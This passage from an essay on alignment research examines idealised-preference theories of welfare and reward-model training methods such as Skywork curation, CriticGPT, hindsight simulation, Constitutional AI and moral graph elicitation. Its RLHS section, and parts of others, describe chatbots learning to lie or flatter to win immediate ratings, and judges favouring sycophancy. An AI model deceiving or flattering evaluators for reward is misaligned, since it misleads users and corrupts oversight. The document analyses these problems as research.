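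In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, error-free version of her would want for her as she actually is. A chess beginner who suddenly knew everything about the game would not need an introductory book, but would want her actual self to read one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes ideal-adviser accounts such as Railton's from "full information" accounts, which are about what the idealised person would want for herself.

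Behavioural economists study how real choices depart from standard models of rationality, and many try to recover "purified" preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes these as the preferences a person would have acted on if psychological mechanisms hadn't distorted her reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, refer to decisions made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use a more cautious rule. They set aside circumstances that affect choices but not welfare, and count one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available.

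Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should aim for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky's proposal covers everyone, while the other four concern one person at a time. It idealises people's character as well as their knowledge, and it is about what an AI should do.

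### Laundering the preferences or limiting the results

Goodin's laundering sets aside some of a person's preferences, often by appeal to other preferences she already has. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin distinguishes input filters from output filters. An output filter removes certain results however many people want them. Constitutional rights usually work this way, by stopping a legislature from passing some laws. An input filter excludes certain desires from the count. Goodin favours input filters because a state that counts one person's wish to humiliate another has already disrespected the second person, even if a right then blocks the policy.

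Input and output filters can also lead to different results, because under an output filter the desires behind a forbidden option still influence the choice among the remaining ones. In the earlier dialect example, prejudiced annotators tipped an otherwise even split towards standard English. An output filter could block responses that mock dialect speakers, but the model would still learn to avoid dialect. An input filter that dropped the prejudiced labels would leave an even split, so dialect and standard English would score equally.

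Goodin offers several grounds for laundering preferences that don't appeal to an outside standard. A choice made in ignorance may misrepresent what the person wants. People may agree to give up meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same, or may wish they didn't have a certain desire. Following Harsanyi, he also argues that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy gives us no reason to help a sadist. His more ambitious argument seems strained. He claims that humiliating someone is satisfying only if society recognises the victim's dignity, so the sadist implicitly wants public policy to respect it. But a sadist who simply enjoys causing pain needn't want that.

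His modest practical suggestion is that legislatures could ban racist justifications from debate while still letting members vote for racist laws. That protects people from an official insult but does not change the votes.

### One choice, several verdicts

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot for feedback on her first novel. It can praise what works, list all forty faults, or help her fix one fault at a time. Tonight, after a long day at work, she picks the praise. In the mornings she picks the full list, because she wants to be published and believes the faults are preventing it. She also wishes she didn't crave praise.

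Dana doesn't know that she would abandon the book if she read the full list as she is now. She also doesn't know that if she often and vividly imagined the rejections and small sales that most novelists face, she would stop wanting to be published, though she would still enjoy writing and hearing what works.

| Proposal | Whose preferences count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | Dana tonight | Praise |
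| Brandt | Dana after repeated, vivid exposure to the facts | Praise |
| Harsanyi | Dana when informed, careful and calm | Full list |
| Railton | The idealised Dana, advising the actual one | One fault at a time |
| Purification, by Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Dana, where the time of day makes no difference | Undecided between praise and the full list |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An idealised humanity, where it agrees | Probably nothing specific to her novel |
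| Laundering | Dana, without the craving she disowns | Full list |

Under Brandt's test, Dana pictures the facts again and again and loses her wish to be published, so praise suits the desires she has left. She also chose praise when she clicked tonight, but for a different reason. Harsanyi's Dana knows the same facts but still wants to be published, if we assume that knowing them changes her less than picturing them repeatedly. She is calm enough to read about forty faults and carry on, so she chooses the list for herself. Railton's adviser knows that the actual Dana would give up if she read the whole list, and recommends one fault at a time.

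Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one fault at a time below both the praise and the full list because Dana never picks it, even though her ideal adviser would recommend it. The rule allows only for mistakes that conflict with information the person already has, and Dana has none about how she would react to the list.

These proposals can lead to different labels, including one that would end Dana's novel, so a developer who wants a reward model to learn "what users would want on reflection" has to say which proposal they mean.

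### Whether one mind can compare every life

Full-information theories assume that a person could compare all the lives open to her from a single, fully informed point of view. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. To compare lives fairly, the idealised person would need to know what each one is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who remembers years as a contented atheist can't also know from the inside a religious life in which doubt never arose.

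Giving the person a better memory or more imagination may not help. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations these theories remove help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". A mind that lacked those limitations might know far more about Dana's options but not care about them in the way any human would.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a similar problem about choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, and she has to compare what those people would feel. Paul's choice between art school and business school in the previous section has this structure.

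Rosati also doubts that a person would have to accept the judgements of their idealised self. Loeb (1995) argues that the idealised self would differ so much from the actual person that its wishes, even its wishes for that person, might have no bearing on what is good for them. Railton's account avoids one mistake, since it doesn't assume that the adviser and the person advised have the same interests. But the adviser still has to compare every life, and Dana could still ask why she should listen to the adviser.

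Fumagalli responds by giving up the fully idealised version, which he calls extreme and untenable. He defends informed preferences, which people can form when they have accurate information about their options and are reasonably consistent. Both conditions come in degrees, and how much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice. Someone deciding how to store garlic oil needs to know about botulism, but not what every possible life is like. This seems a good answer for most questions people ask a chatbot. It helps much less with Paul, because he doesn't know what it would be like to live with a banker's values.

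### When the order of learning matters

Full-information theories also assume that there is one answer to what a person would want once she knew the facts. An ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same probabilities whether she learns fact A or fact B first. No such rule governs desires, so what a person would want could depend on the order in which she learned the facts.

Suppose the strength of Dana's wish to be published is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she will send the novel to publishers if it ends above 0.5. Learning how few copies most novels sell halves the wish. Meeting a reader whom a novel helped through an illness adds 0.3. The two orders give

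$$0.6 \to 0.3 \to 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \to 0.9 \to 0.45.$$

She sends it off in the first case and not in the second, though she has learned the same things.

A defender could count only preferences that stay the same whatever order the person learns the facts in. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar restriction, since the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Such a theory would not cover many real choices, including Dana's. It is also hard to check whether a preference qualifies, because even ten facts can be learned in more than 3.6 million orders. Fumagalli's narrower requirement reduces the problem because a person needs fewer facts for her preference to count as informed.

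### No rational agent inside

Purification assumes that there is an undistorted preference to recover. Infante and colleagues challenge this with an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. One group chose between a mug and various sums of money. The other group was given the mug and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the group that chose and $7.12 for the group given the mug.

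Psychologists can explain the difference, since people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But the explanation doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low. In another study, workers chose a snack to eat a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon. Again, it is unclear whether choosing an apple or a Mars bar was the mistake.

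According to Infante and colleagues, economists who speak of a true preference in these cases are imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and no psychological theory describes such an agent. They accept that some choices are mistakes, such as buying electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers when the electricity is the same. Everyone can rank the suppliers' prices, but there is no comparable ranking for apples and Mars bars.

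Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He imagined a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them. We can infer that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational, without claiming that a hidden part of her already does. *The econ within or the econ above* (2022) develops this reply by defining purified preferences as those of a version of the person who is structurally rational but otherwise as similar to her as possible. Structural rationality concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, knows the choice is up to her, and still intends to eat cake. Replacing her intention to eat cake makes her attitudes consistent, however she came to have them.

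This answers the charge about an inner agent, but not the question about the mug. The paper acknowledges that any one of several equally small changes could make a person consistent. A student who would value the mug at $3.12 as a buyer and $7.12 as a seller could raise the first figure or lower the second. Similarly, the woman could give up her intention to stay healthy instead of her intention to eat cake. To prefer one change over the other, an economist has to say which attitude matters more.

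It is also unclear why the preferences of a hypothetical person should matter for a real one. The paper treats them as evidence of the real person's welfare. If the woman's attitudes become consistent and nothing else changes, what is good for her probably hasn't changed either, so her consistent preferences are also evidence of what is good for her while she is inconsistent. A critic might object that, if we give her an apple, she will trade it for chocolate and perhaps pay extra to do so. The paper replies that evidence about what is good for her isn't enough to decide what to do. Similarly, Dana might benefit from knowing all forty faults but not from getting a list of them tonight.

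Fumagalli argues that purification can succeed without finding a single true value. If someone's willingness to pay varies with the wording of the question, an economist can still estimate the lowest and highest plausible figures. For a student whose valuations matched the two medians, offers above $7.12 would be worth taking, offers below $3.12 would not, and offers in between would be undecided. A range like this is often good enough for setting policy, but a reward model has to give each response one score, so the developer would have to choose a point in the range or keep such cases out of the training data.

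### Choosing the ideal conditions

Idealising preferences involves value judgements, even though it seems to add only facts and logic to what people already want. Fumagalli quotes two economists who call the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative". Harsanyi's condition, for example, requires someone to decide which state of mind is most suited to rational choice, and it isn't obvious whether a grieving man sees his priorities more clearly now or a year from now.

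Theorists also disagree about how much idealisation may change a person. Greaves and Lederman (2016) report in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that some require the idealised person to keep her fundamental values, while others allow those values to change. Under the stricter rule, Brandt's treatment would go too far if being published were one of Dana's fundamental values. Greaves and Lederman themselves exclude conditions that rest on a prior view of what is good, such as a rule that no rational person would spend her life counting blades of grass, because the account would then depend on another theory of the good. Sarch similarly argues that if full information includes the truth about what makes a life go well, appealing to informed preferences explains nothing.

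A LessWrong post on Sobel's paper, *Against Utilitarianism*, quotes a passage that makes the choice of conditions harder to justify. If people's responses merely track what is good, the reason to improve their conditions is obvious, like the reason to read a thermometer in good light. But those who idealise preferences typically think that the idealised response *makes* something good, so they can't say that better conditions bring people closer to an independent truth. The post leaves open whether this is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition.

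A developer can avoid this difficulty by treating idealised preferences as evidence and choosing the conditions that make annotators most reliable. She would still need Hausman's platitudes, or something like them, to judge reliability. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing informed preferences usually involves value judgements, but thinks this follows from the idea of welfare itself and would affect any theory. He also points out that people often endorse the modest conditions. In experiments, many participants wanted to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them.

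This defence favours modest conditions, though it doesn't make any conditions neutral. Hardly anyone would object to telling people about botulism before asking how to store garlic oil. Asking what humanity would want if people were more as they wished to be depends on much more disputed judgements, including how far a person may change before her wishes are no longer her own.

### What a training procedure would need

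A developer who claims that a reward model has learned idealised preferences should first state the condition precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. "After reading these two safety facts, answering three questions about them correctly and taking at least five minutes" is specific enough, but "on reflection" is too vague. The developer must also say whether the informed person is choosing for herself or advising someone else, since the two led to different preferences in Dana's case. Annotators resemble Railton's adviser, except that they know little about the person they are advising.

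The developer then needs a way to approximate the condition. The direct way is to create it and collect labels from people who meet it. Fumagalli mentions that economists already use factual questions to check whether people understood a choice, and eye-tracking to check whether they looked at all the options. The indirect way is to predict informed choices from ordinary ones. *The econ within or the econ above* describes one such method, meant for doctors who choose on behalf of patients, which fits a model of choice that includes known biases and then removes them. This works only if the assumed biases are right, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate what people want from their mistakes by looking at behaviour alone.

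Finally, the developer needs to test whether the approximation worked, using informed choices that were not used in training. Suppose 70% of ordinary annotators prefer praise to a list of faults, but only 40% of annotators who meet the stated condition do. A reward model that predicts 42% is close to the informed preference, while one that predicts 68% has learned the ordinary preference. The second model would still do better on the usual accuracy check, because that check compares scores with ordinary labels.

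Passing this test shows that the model predicts choices under one condition. To claim that it has learned what people would want with still more information, the developer would need evidence that people's choices change less and less as conditions improve. If the share who prefer praise goes from 70% to 45% with the main facts, 41% with more time and 40% after a discussion, a figure near 40% is a reasonable guess. If the share instead goes from 70% to 45%, 58% and 49%, the developer has no basis for extrapolating. Presenting the facts in different orders would show whether order matters, but no finite series of tests can rule out that one more fact would change the result.

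The developer could also ask people whether they stand by their original choice or their informed one. In Wu's experiment, many participants defended answers they had never chosen, so it would be safer to ask on another day, without telling people which choice came first.

None of these tests can be applied to coherent extrapolated volition, because nobody can collect labels from a humanity that has grown up further together. An AI might predict what such people would want, but a developer could check its predictions only in small cases, such as how a group's views change after a week of learning and discussion. Success would be some evidence, though a week is a small part of the change Yudkowsky had in mind. For now, a developer could support a claim such as "this model predicts what people choose once they know about botulism", which is much narrower than a claim about idealised preferences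 in general.

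## How training pipelines correct human judgements

Developers can't collect labels from fully informed, perfectly rational people, but they already correct ordinary labels in several ways. They choose which labels to keep, give annotators more information, replace annotators' standards with written ones, or ask people for the values behind their choices. Some corrections bring a label closer to what the same person would have chosen under better conditions. Others replace that person's judgement with the developer's, and a single pipeline can do both.

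### Guidelines, checks and curation

A developer can change a reward model without changing anyone's mind, by deciding whose labels count. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* did this on a large scale:

1. They gathered about 40 million labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources. For the pairs in the first stage, language models noted how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging it.
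2. Human annotators judged a small share of the pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves and discarded pairs they couldn't decide.
3. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The developers trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched for new pairs like those it got wrong. They went through this cycle eight times.
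4. No human took part in sorting the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One filter kept a label only if it agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked labels and with at least one other automated judge.

To find out which part of the human work mattered, the developers had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs. The labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score, initially 71.0, by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had the notes and guidelines, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Much of what looked like poor judgement was apparently due to a lack of time or tools.

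The developers also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-checked labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |

These figures measure agreement with labels from annotators who followed the project's own protocol, so methods closer to that protocol had an advantage. Unaided people were not necessarily wrong on the 19% of objective pairs where they disagreed with those labels. The protocol's influence hardly matters for factual questions, because a search can settle who is right, but on subjective questions 84% shows only how well a method reproduces this team's taste.

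The team had fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total if they kept up that pace. Those labels guided the selection of 26 million pairs, so any quirk the annotators shared could affect many of them. The developers acknowledge that a separate guideline for each pair may miss minority preferences. Discarding undecidable pairs has a similar effect, since it removes cases in which both answers may be equally good.

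Consistency checks select labels by comparing an annotator's answers to the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items in different sessions, rewording them and changing their order. If someone gives very different ratings to the same routine greeting, the developer excludes those ratings or gives them less weight. If the answers depend on the wording, the developer rewrites the question. The developer then trains on the answers that pass these checks and preserves any disagreement among them.

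Consistency checks remove guesses, but they can also remove people who honestly changed their minds, and they don't catch stable errors. An annotator who always rejects regional dialect, for example, passes every check. The checks therefore bring the data closer to what annotators firmly prefer, which may still be far from what they would prefer if they knew more. Skywork's protocol supplies some of that knowledge by requiring annotators to look up facts, but its instructions on which qualities to reward substitute the designer's judgement for theirs.

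### Critiques from language models

A language model's written critique can also show annotators what is wrong with a response. An annotator who would have missed a mistake may recognise it once the critique points it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

One model writes a response, another lists its faults, and the annotator reads both before giving a label. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested whether such critiques find real faults in model-written code. People inserted bugs into the code so that the location of these errors was known. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than qualified people paid to review the code. Annotators also preferred the models' critiques to human ones more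 than 80% of the time.

Deliberately inserted bugs give better evidence of how well CriticGPT finds faults in code than annotators' preferences do, since annotators might prefer a critique because it is long or confident. Critic models also flag trivial faults and report some that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone. CriticGPT is now old, so its exact error rates matter less than the finding that human reviewers could still improve on its critiques.

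In the garlic oil example, the dangerous response A got 56% of the labels because only 30% of annotators knew about botulism. Suppose a critique explains the danger and convinces 90% of those who didn't know. Then only 7% of annotators remain uninformed, and A's share falls to 0.07 × 0.8 = 5.6%. But a false critique claiming that refrigeration makes the oil toxic might convince just as many people. Annotators who need help judging a response often need help judging the critique too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a further step called debate, in which two copies of a system point out flaws in each other's answers and a human decides between them.

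Accurate critiques bring a label closer to the annotator's informed preference, because she still applies her own standard. But if the critic selects which faults to mention, it also influences that standard. A critic that always lists safety problems and never mentions dullness will produce labels that favour cautious responses, even if everything it writes is true.

Reasons can also travel in the other direction, from people to the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) concerns reward models that write a critique before choosing between two responses, and uses human critiques to improve them. Its evaluation checks whether the model's reasons match those people gave. If the human feedback contains $h$ points, the model makes $a$ claims, and $M$ of them match, the score is

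$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}.$$

A model that makes six claims and matches three of a person's four points scores 6/10. The test could expose a reward model that picks the right poem because it is longer, a flaw that an ordinary accuracy check would miss. But GPT-5.5 compiles the list of human points, so if it misreads the feedback, the model is scored against that mistake.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

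A critique tells the annotator about the response. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tell her what happened next. They argue that ordinary RLHF asks people to predict whether advice will turn out well, and so rewards a chatbot for making them too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A user, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
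2. A language model simulates the outcome without seeing what the chatbot told the user.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. The developer uses these judgements in place of immediate ones to train the chatbot.

Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution and none in the shop has it. A suitable set at the lowest price would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If she thinks a set has 8K with probability $p$, she expects buying it to be worth

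$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

A chatbot that lies convincingly might raise $p$ to 0.9, so the purchase seems worth 0.8 when she gives her rating. If the chatbot is honest, she buys nothing and the value is 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Suppose instead that the simulator determines whether the set has 8K, and wrongly outputs yes 20% of the time. The lie is then worth −0.6 on average, so the feedback favours honesty.

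The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't persuade it to produce a better outcome. But if it wrongly answered yes more than half the time, training would again favor the lie. The method removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator but adds any systematic errors the simulator makes.

Liang and colleagues tested two chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios with assigned requirements. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service out of 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

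| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that surveyed customers straight after the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The result is narrower than it looks from the numbers. The participants were real, but a language model produced both the training feedback and the simulated outcomes. The study also measured success by a product's price and whether it met one stated requirement, which is close to what the training had rewarded. The effect may be broader, though. On a separate set of tests, a model trained only on shopping conversations hallucinated less than before, while one trained on immediate feedback did not improve on average.

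This correction comes closest of those in use to the informed preferences that Fumagalli defends, because the evaluator's aims stay the same and only her information improves. The designer still decides which consequences to reveal and when to stop the simulation. If it stops after one dinner, the evaluator sees no harm in keeping the garlic oil in the cupboard. The formal argument also assumes the user's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover Bob, the sceptic who would approve of conspiracy theories after his conversion.

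Lies that have good consequences pose a different problem. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) points out that exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to follow it. A system judged only by health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Preventing this requires a rule about honesty that holds even when lying would lead to a good outcome.

### Feedback from written principles

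Such rules are the basis of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developer fine-tunes it on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles. A reward model fitted to these comparisons guides further training, as one fitted to human labels would.

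*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) says that researchers have taken principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic and OpenAI also use their own written standards in training.

When a model labels responses using a constitution of written principles, the labels no longer reflect a human annotator's fatigue or private reasons for choosing a response. They depend instead on the wording of the principles and how the model interprets them. *C3AI* (2025) reviews earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about what is good for humanity made an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. *C3AI* also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle in its constitution.

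In the Skywork project, language models worked from nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators, yet on their own they often failed to match the human-checked labels on subjective pairs. This suggests that the guidelines left a good deal undecided.

By default, this method replaces the annotator's judgement with the designer's. The designer might have written down what people would want on reflection, but the procedure includes no test of whether they did.

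### Drafting principles with the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tries to give the public a say in the principles used to train a model. The researchers invited people to propose guidelines for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. They used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote these as principles, and trained a model on them.

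The voting platform Pol.is highlights statements that have support across different groups of voters, a practice called bridging. Suppose 80 people belong to one group and 20 to another. Statement S has the support of 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 78% overall. Statement T has 65% and 70%, or 66% overall. An ordinary vote puts S first. If the platform instead ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, T wins by 65% to 10%. This protects the smaller group from a statement that few of its members support.

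The danger is that everyone can support a statement that has very little content. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some that the process produced, including that the AI should always do the right thing and that it should not give advice. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate could vote for the first and expect opposite behaviour from the model. Taken literally, the second would prevent a chatbot from telling anyone how to store garlic oil.

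Researchers still interpret the public's votes before they reach the model. Huang and colleagues' list of contributions shows that the four people who led the project also worked together to turn the public's statements into principles. Some rewriting was necessary because hundreds of overlapping comments can't serve as instructions, but each rewording could change what people voted for. The project could have checked by asking voters whether they recognised their view in the finished principle. The public's judgement replaces part of the designer's, but it is mostly people's first reaction to a statement, not what they would think after discussing it.

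### Whether written principles escape human feedback

A model trained on written principles still depends on human judgement, even though no annotator has to choose between two responses. People wrote the principles, and the model that applies them learned from human text and often from human ratings too.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that principles such as "be helpful and harmless" don't resolve the conflict between their parts. For example, when someone asks how to confront an abusive relative and the most helpful answer carries some risk, the judge still has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more. Caputo compares the model to a court judge, who starts from a general rule and learns what it means from earlier cases. Skywork's figures fit that comparison, because the language models improved greatly when they had cases to follow. Those cases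 were human-labelled examples in the prompt, so the method still relied on human feedback.

Without such examples, the model relies on what it has already learned. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges preferred sycophantic responses much more often than people did. If a constitution asks for "supportive" answers, a judge with that bias will probably interpret the word as an instruction to agree with the user.

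A single language model used as a judge can also mislabel every example in the same way if it misreads an instruction, whereas human annotators can outvote the few who misread it. Skywork's developers combined several models to limit the bias of any one of them, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Outsiders can read a written principle and object to it, which is a clear advantage over 100,000 clicks. Klingefjord and colleagues think this advantage is limited, because it is hard to tell which principle led to a particular answer. A developer could help by having the judge cite a principle for each label and publishing disputed cases, much as courts do.

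Spizzirri also objects that principles go out of date. His example is "transparency", which might once have meant giving a clear explanation. Once a system can write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the word could mean either clarity or faithfulness, and the old text doesn't specify which. He accepts that the argument applies only to principles that nobody revises. The argument is a good reason to keep revising principles, but each revision requires more human judgement.

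### The values behind a choice

Klingefjord and colleagues think both clicks and slogans leave out what people care about when they choose. Their method, moral graph elicitation, tries to recover it through an interview:

1. A participant reads a difficult prompt, for example one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot asks about meaningful choices the participant has made and what she paid attention to in making them.
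3. It writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of these points. The list leaves out anything that is merely a means to an end. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend, whether the place allows an intimate conversation can go on the card, but whether it is open can't.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation. A value is wiser if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other one.
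5. The researchers combine these judgements in a moral graph, whose arrows run from each value to the wiser one.

In Dana's case, a label records only that she picked praise for her novel. An interviewer might learn that she looks for the places where a reader stopped caring about the characters. A chatbot would learn much more from that about how to help her, including with her next novel.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive prompts. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated experts in advance.

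Those percentages measure how people felt about the process, and people may feel well represented by any attentive interviewer. A participant might approve a card that the chatbot had largely written for her, just as some people in Wu's experiment defended an answer they had rejected. The researchers could test this by occasionally showing people someone else's card as their own. They left training a model on the graph to future work, so the study doesn't show whether the method improves a chatbot's behaviour.

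The method removes political slogans by design, and may also remove some sincere convictions. In the paper's examples for the abortion prompt, "follow the word of the religious leader" counts as a rule, not a value. The nearest value is for the chatbot to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer who thinks her priest has authority from God may feel that this translation leaves out that authority, which was the part that mattered. The participants judge which values are wiser, so the method does approximate what they would endorse on reflection, but the designers' theory determines what can go on a card.

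*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) generalises this approach as "thick models of value". A thick model records what people choose, why they care about it, and how their values relate to each other. Suppose one community ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse. A preference ordering shows only that they disagree. If the model also records that the first community sees free speech as a way to find the truth, and that the second wants to protect people's dignity, the two communities can discuss those reasons.

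Deliberation, in which annotators discuss cases with each other, changes how people reason before they answer. A developer would give two communities of annotators the same cases, have them exchange reasons, and then collect their judgements again. The discussion could expose a mistaken assumption that no annotator had questioned alone. It could also favour articulate people, or lead participants to give in just to reach agreement. Asking them again in private a week later would help the developer tell whether they had been persuaded or had yielded to social pressure.

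Like other critics of idealised preferences, Edelman and colleagues object that correcting preferences requires outside value judgements. But thick models require them too, since somebody has to decide that friendship is a value and an addiction is not. Edelman and colleagues reply that a thick model works like a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without choosing anyone's words. The religious example suggests that these limits can also affect content. In their own comparison of approaches, they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. All three people who wrote the moral graph paper also co-wrote this one, so it isn't independent support.

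### Aspirations and an objective floor

Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward flattery in their ratings, so developers should train for what people say they want and disregard the ratings that conflict with it. They propose making a system as competent as possible within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call competence and these three constraints a "floor".

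A constraint rules out any answer that breaks it, however much users like the answer, whereas a high enough score can outweigh the penalty on agreement described earlier. The system may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no acceptable answer exists, the system refuses to answer.

Kazeev and Phan allow many differences above the floor. They argue that a system should adapt its language and assumptions to the user's culture, and should present a range of views where reasonable people disagree, such as on how to weigh economic growth against conservation. They object to representing values that fall below the floor, even popular ones. For example, they cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

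Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. But someone can believe this and hate it. The figure measures how people think their society works, not what they want an AI system to do.

Pluralists, who want AI to represent the values people really hold, object that the floor is the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than popularity, since facts can refute a claim and outcomes can show that advice was bad. This is convincing for the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, and few people who preferred the agreeable answer would stand by it once they knew it was false, so the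 floor matches informed preference in this case.

People's aspirations can also conflict with a fixed honesty constraint. Suppose most people, after careful thought, would want a chatbot to tell a dying man a comforting lie about his estranged son. The system should lie if aspirations justify the honesty floor, but not if honesty is a fixed constraint. Kazeev and Phan choose the constraint, so here the designer's judgement overrides even a considered preference.

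A bigger difficulty is that the floor doesn't rule out everything they want it to. They write that values about gender roles have no external test, and elsewhere that systems should adapt to values without such a test if those values respect the floor. Yet they also object to a system that reproduces a population's misogyny. Lawfulness doesn't settle the matter either. By their own figures, 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex, and a state can enforce such a law predictably. They reply that respect for the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, but to identify the unjust statutes they need a further principle, such as equal rights, which isn't on their list.

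Kazeev and Phan point out that leading pluralist proposals also exclude hateful or unreasonable responses. Both sides therefore accept limits but disagree about what they should be and who should set them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the affected people negotiate the standard. Kazeev and Phan object that people with unacceptable values could then write those values into it.

If a father asked a chatbot to help him persuade his daughter to marry within their caste, it could write him a letter that is accurate, honest, lawful and well suited to his purpose. Kazeev and Phan list caste segregation among the things an AI should not endorse, but none of their four standards explains why the chatbot should refuse to write the letter.
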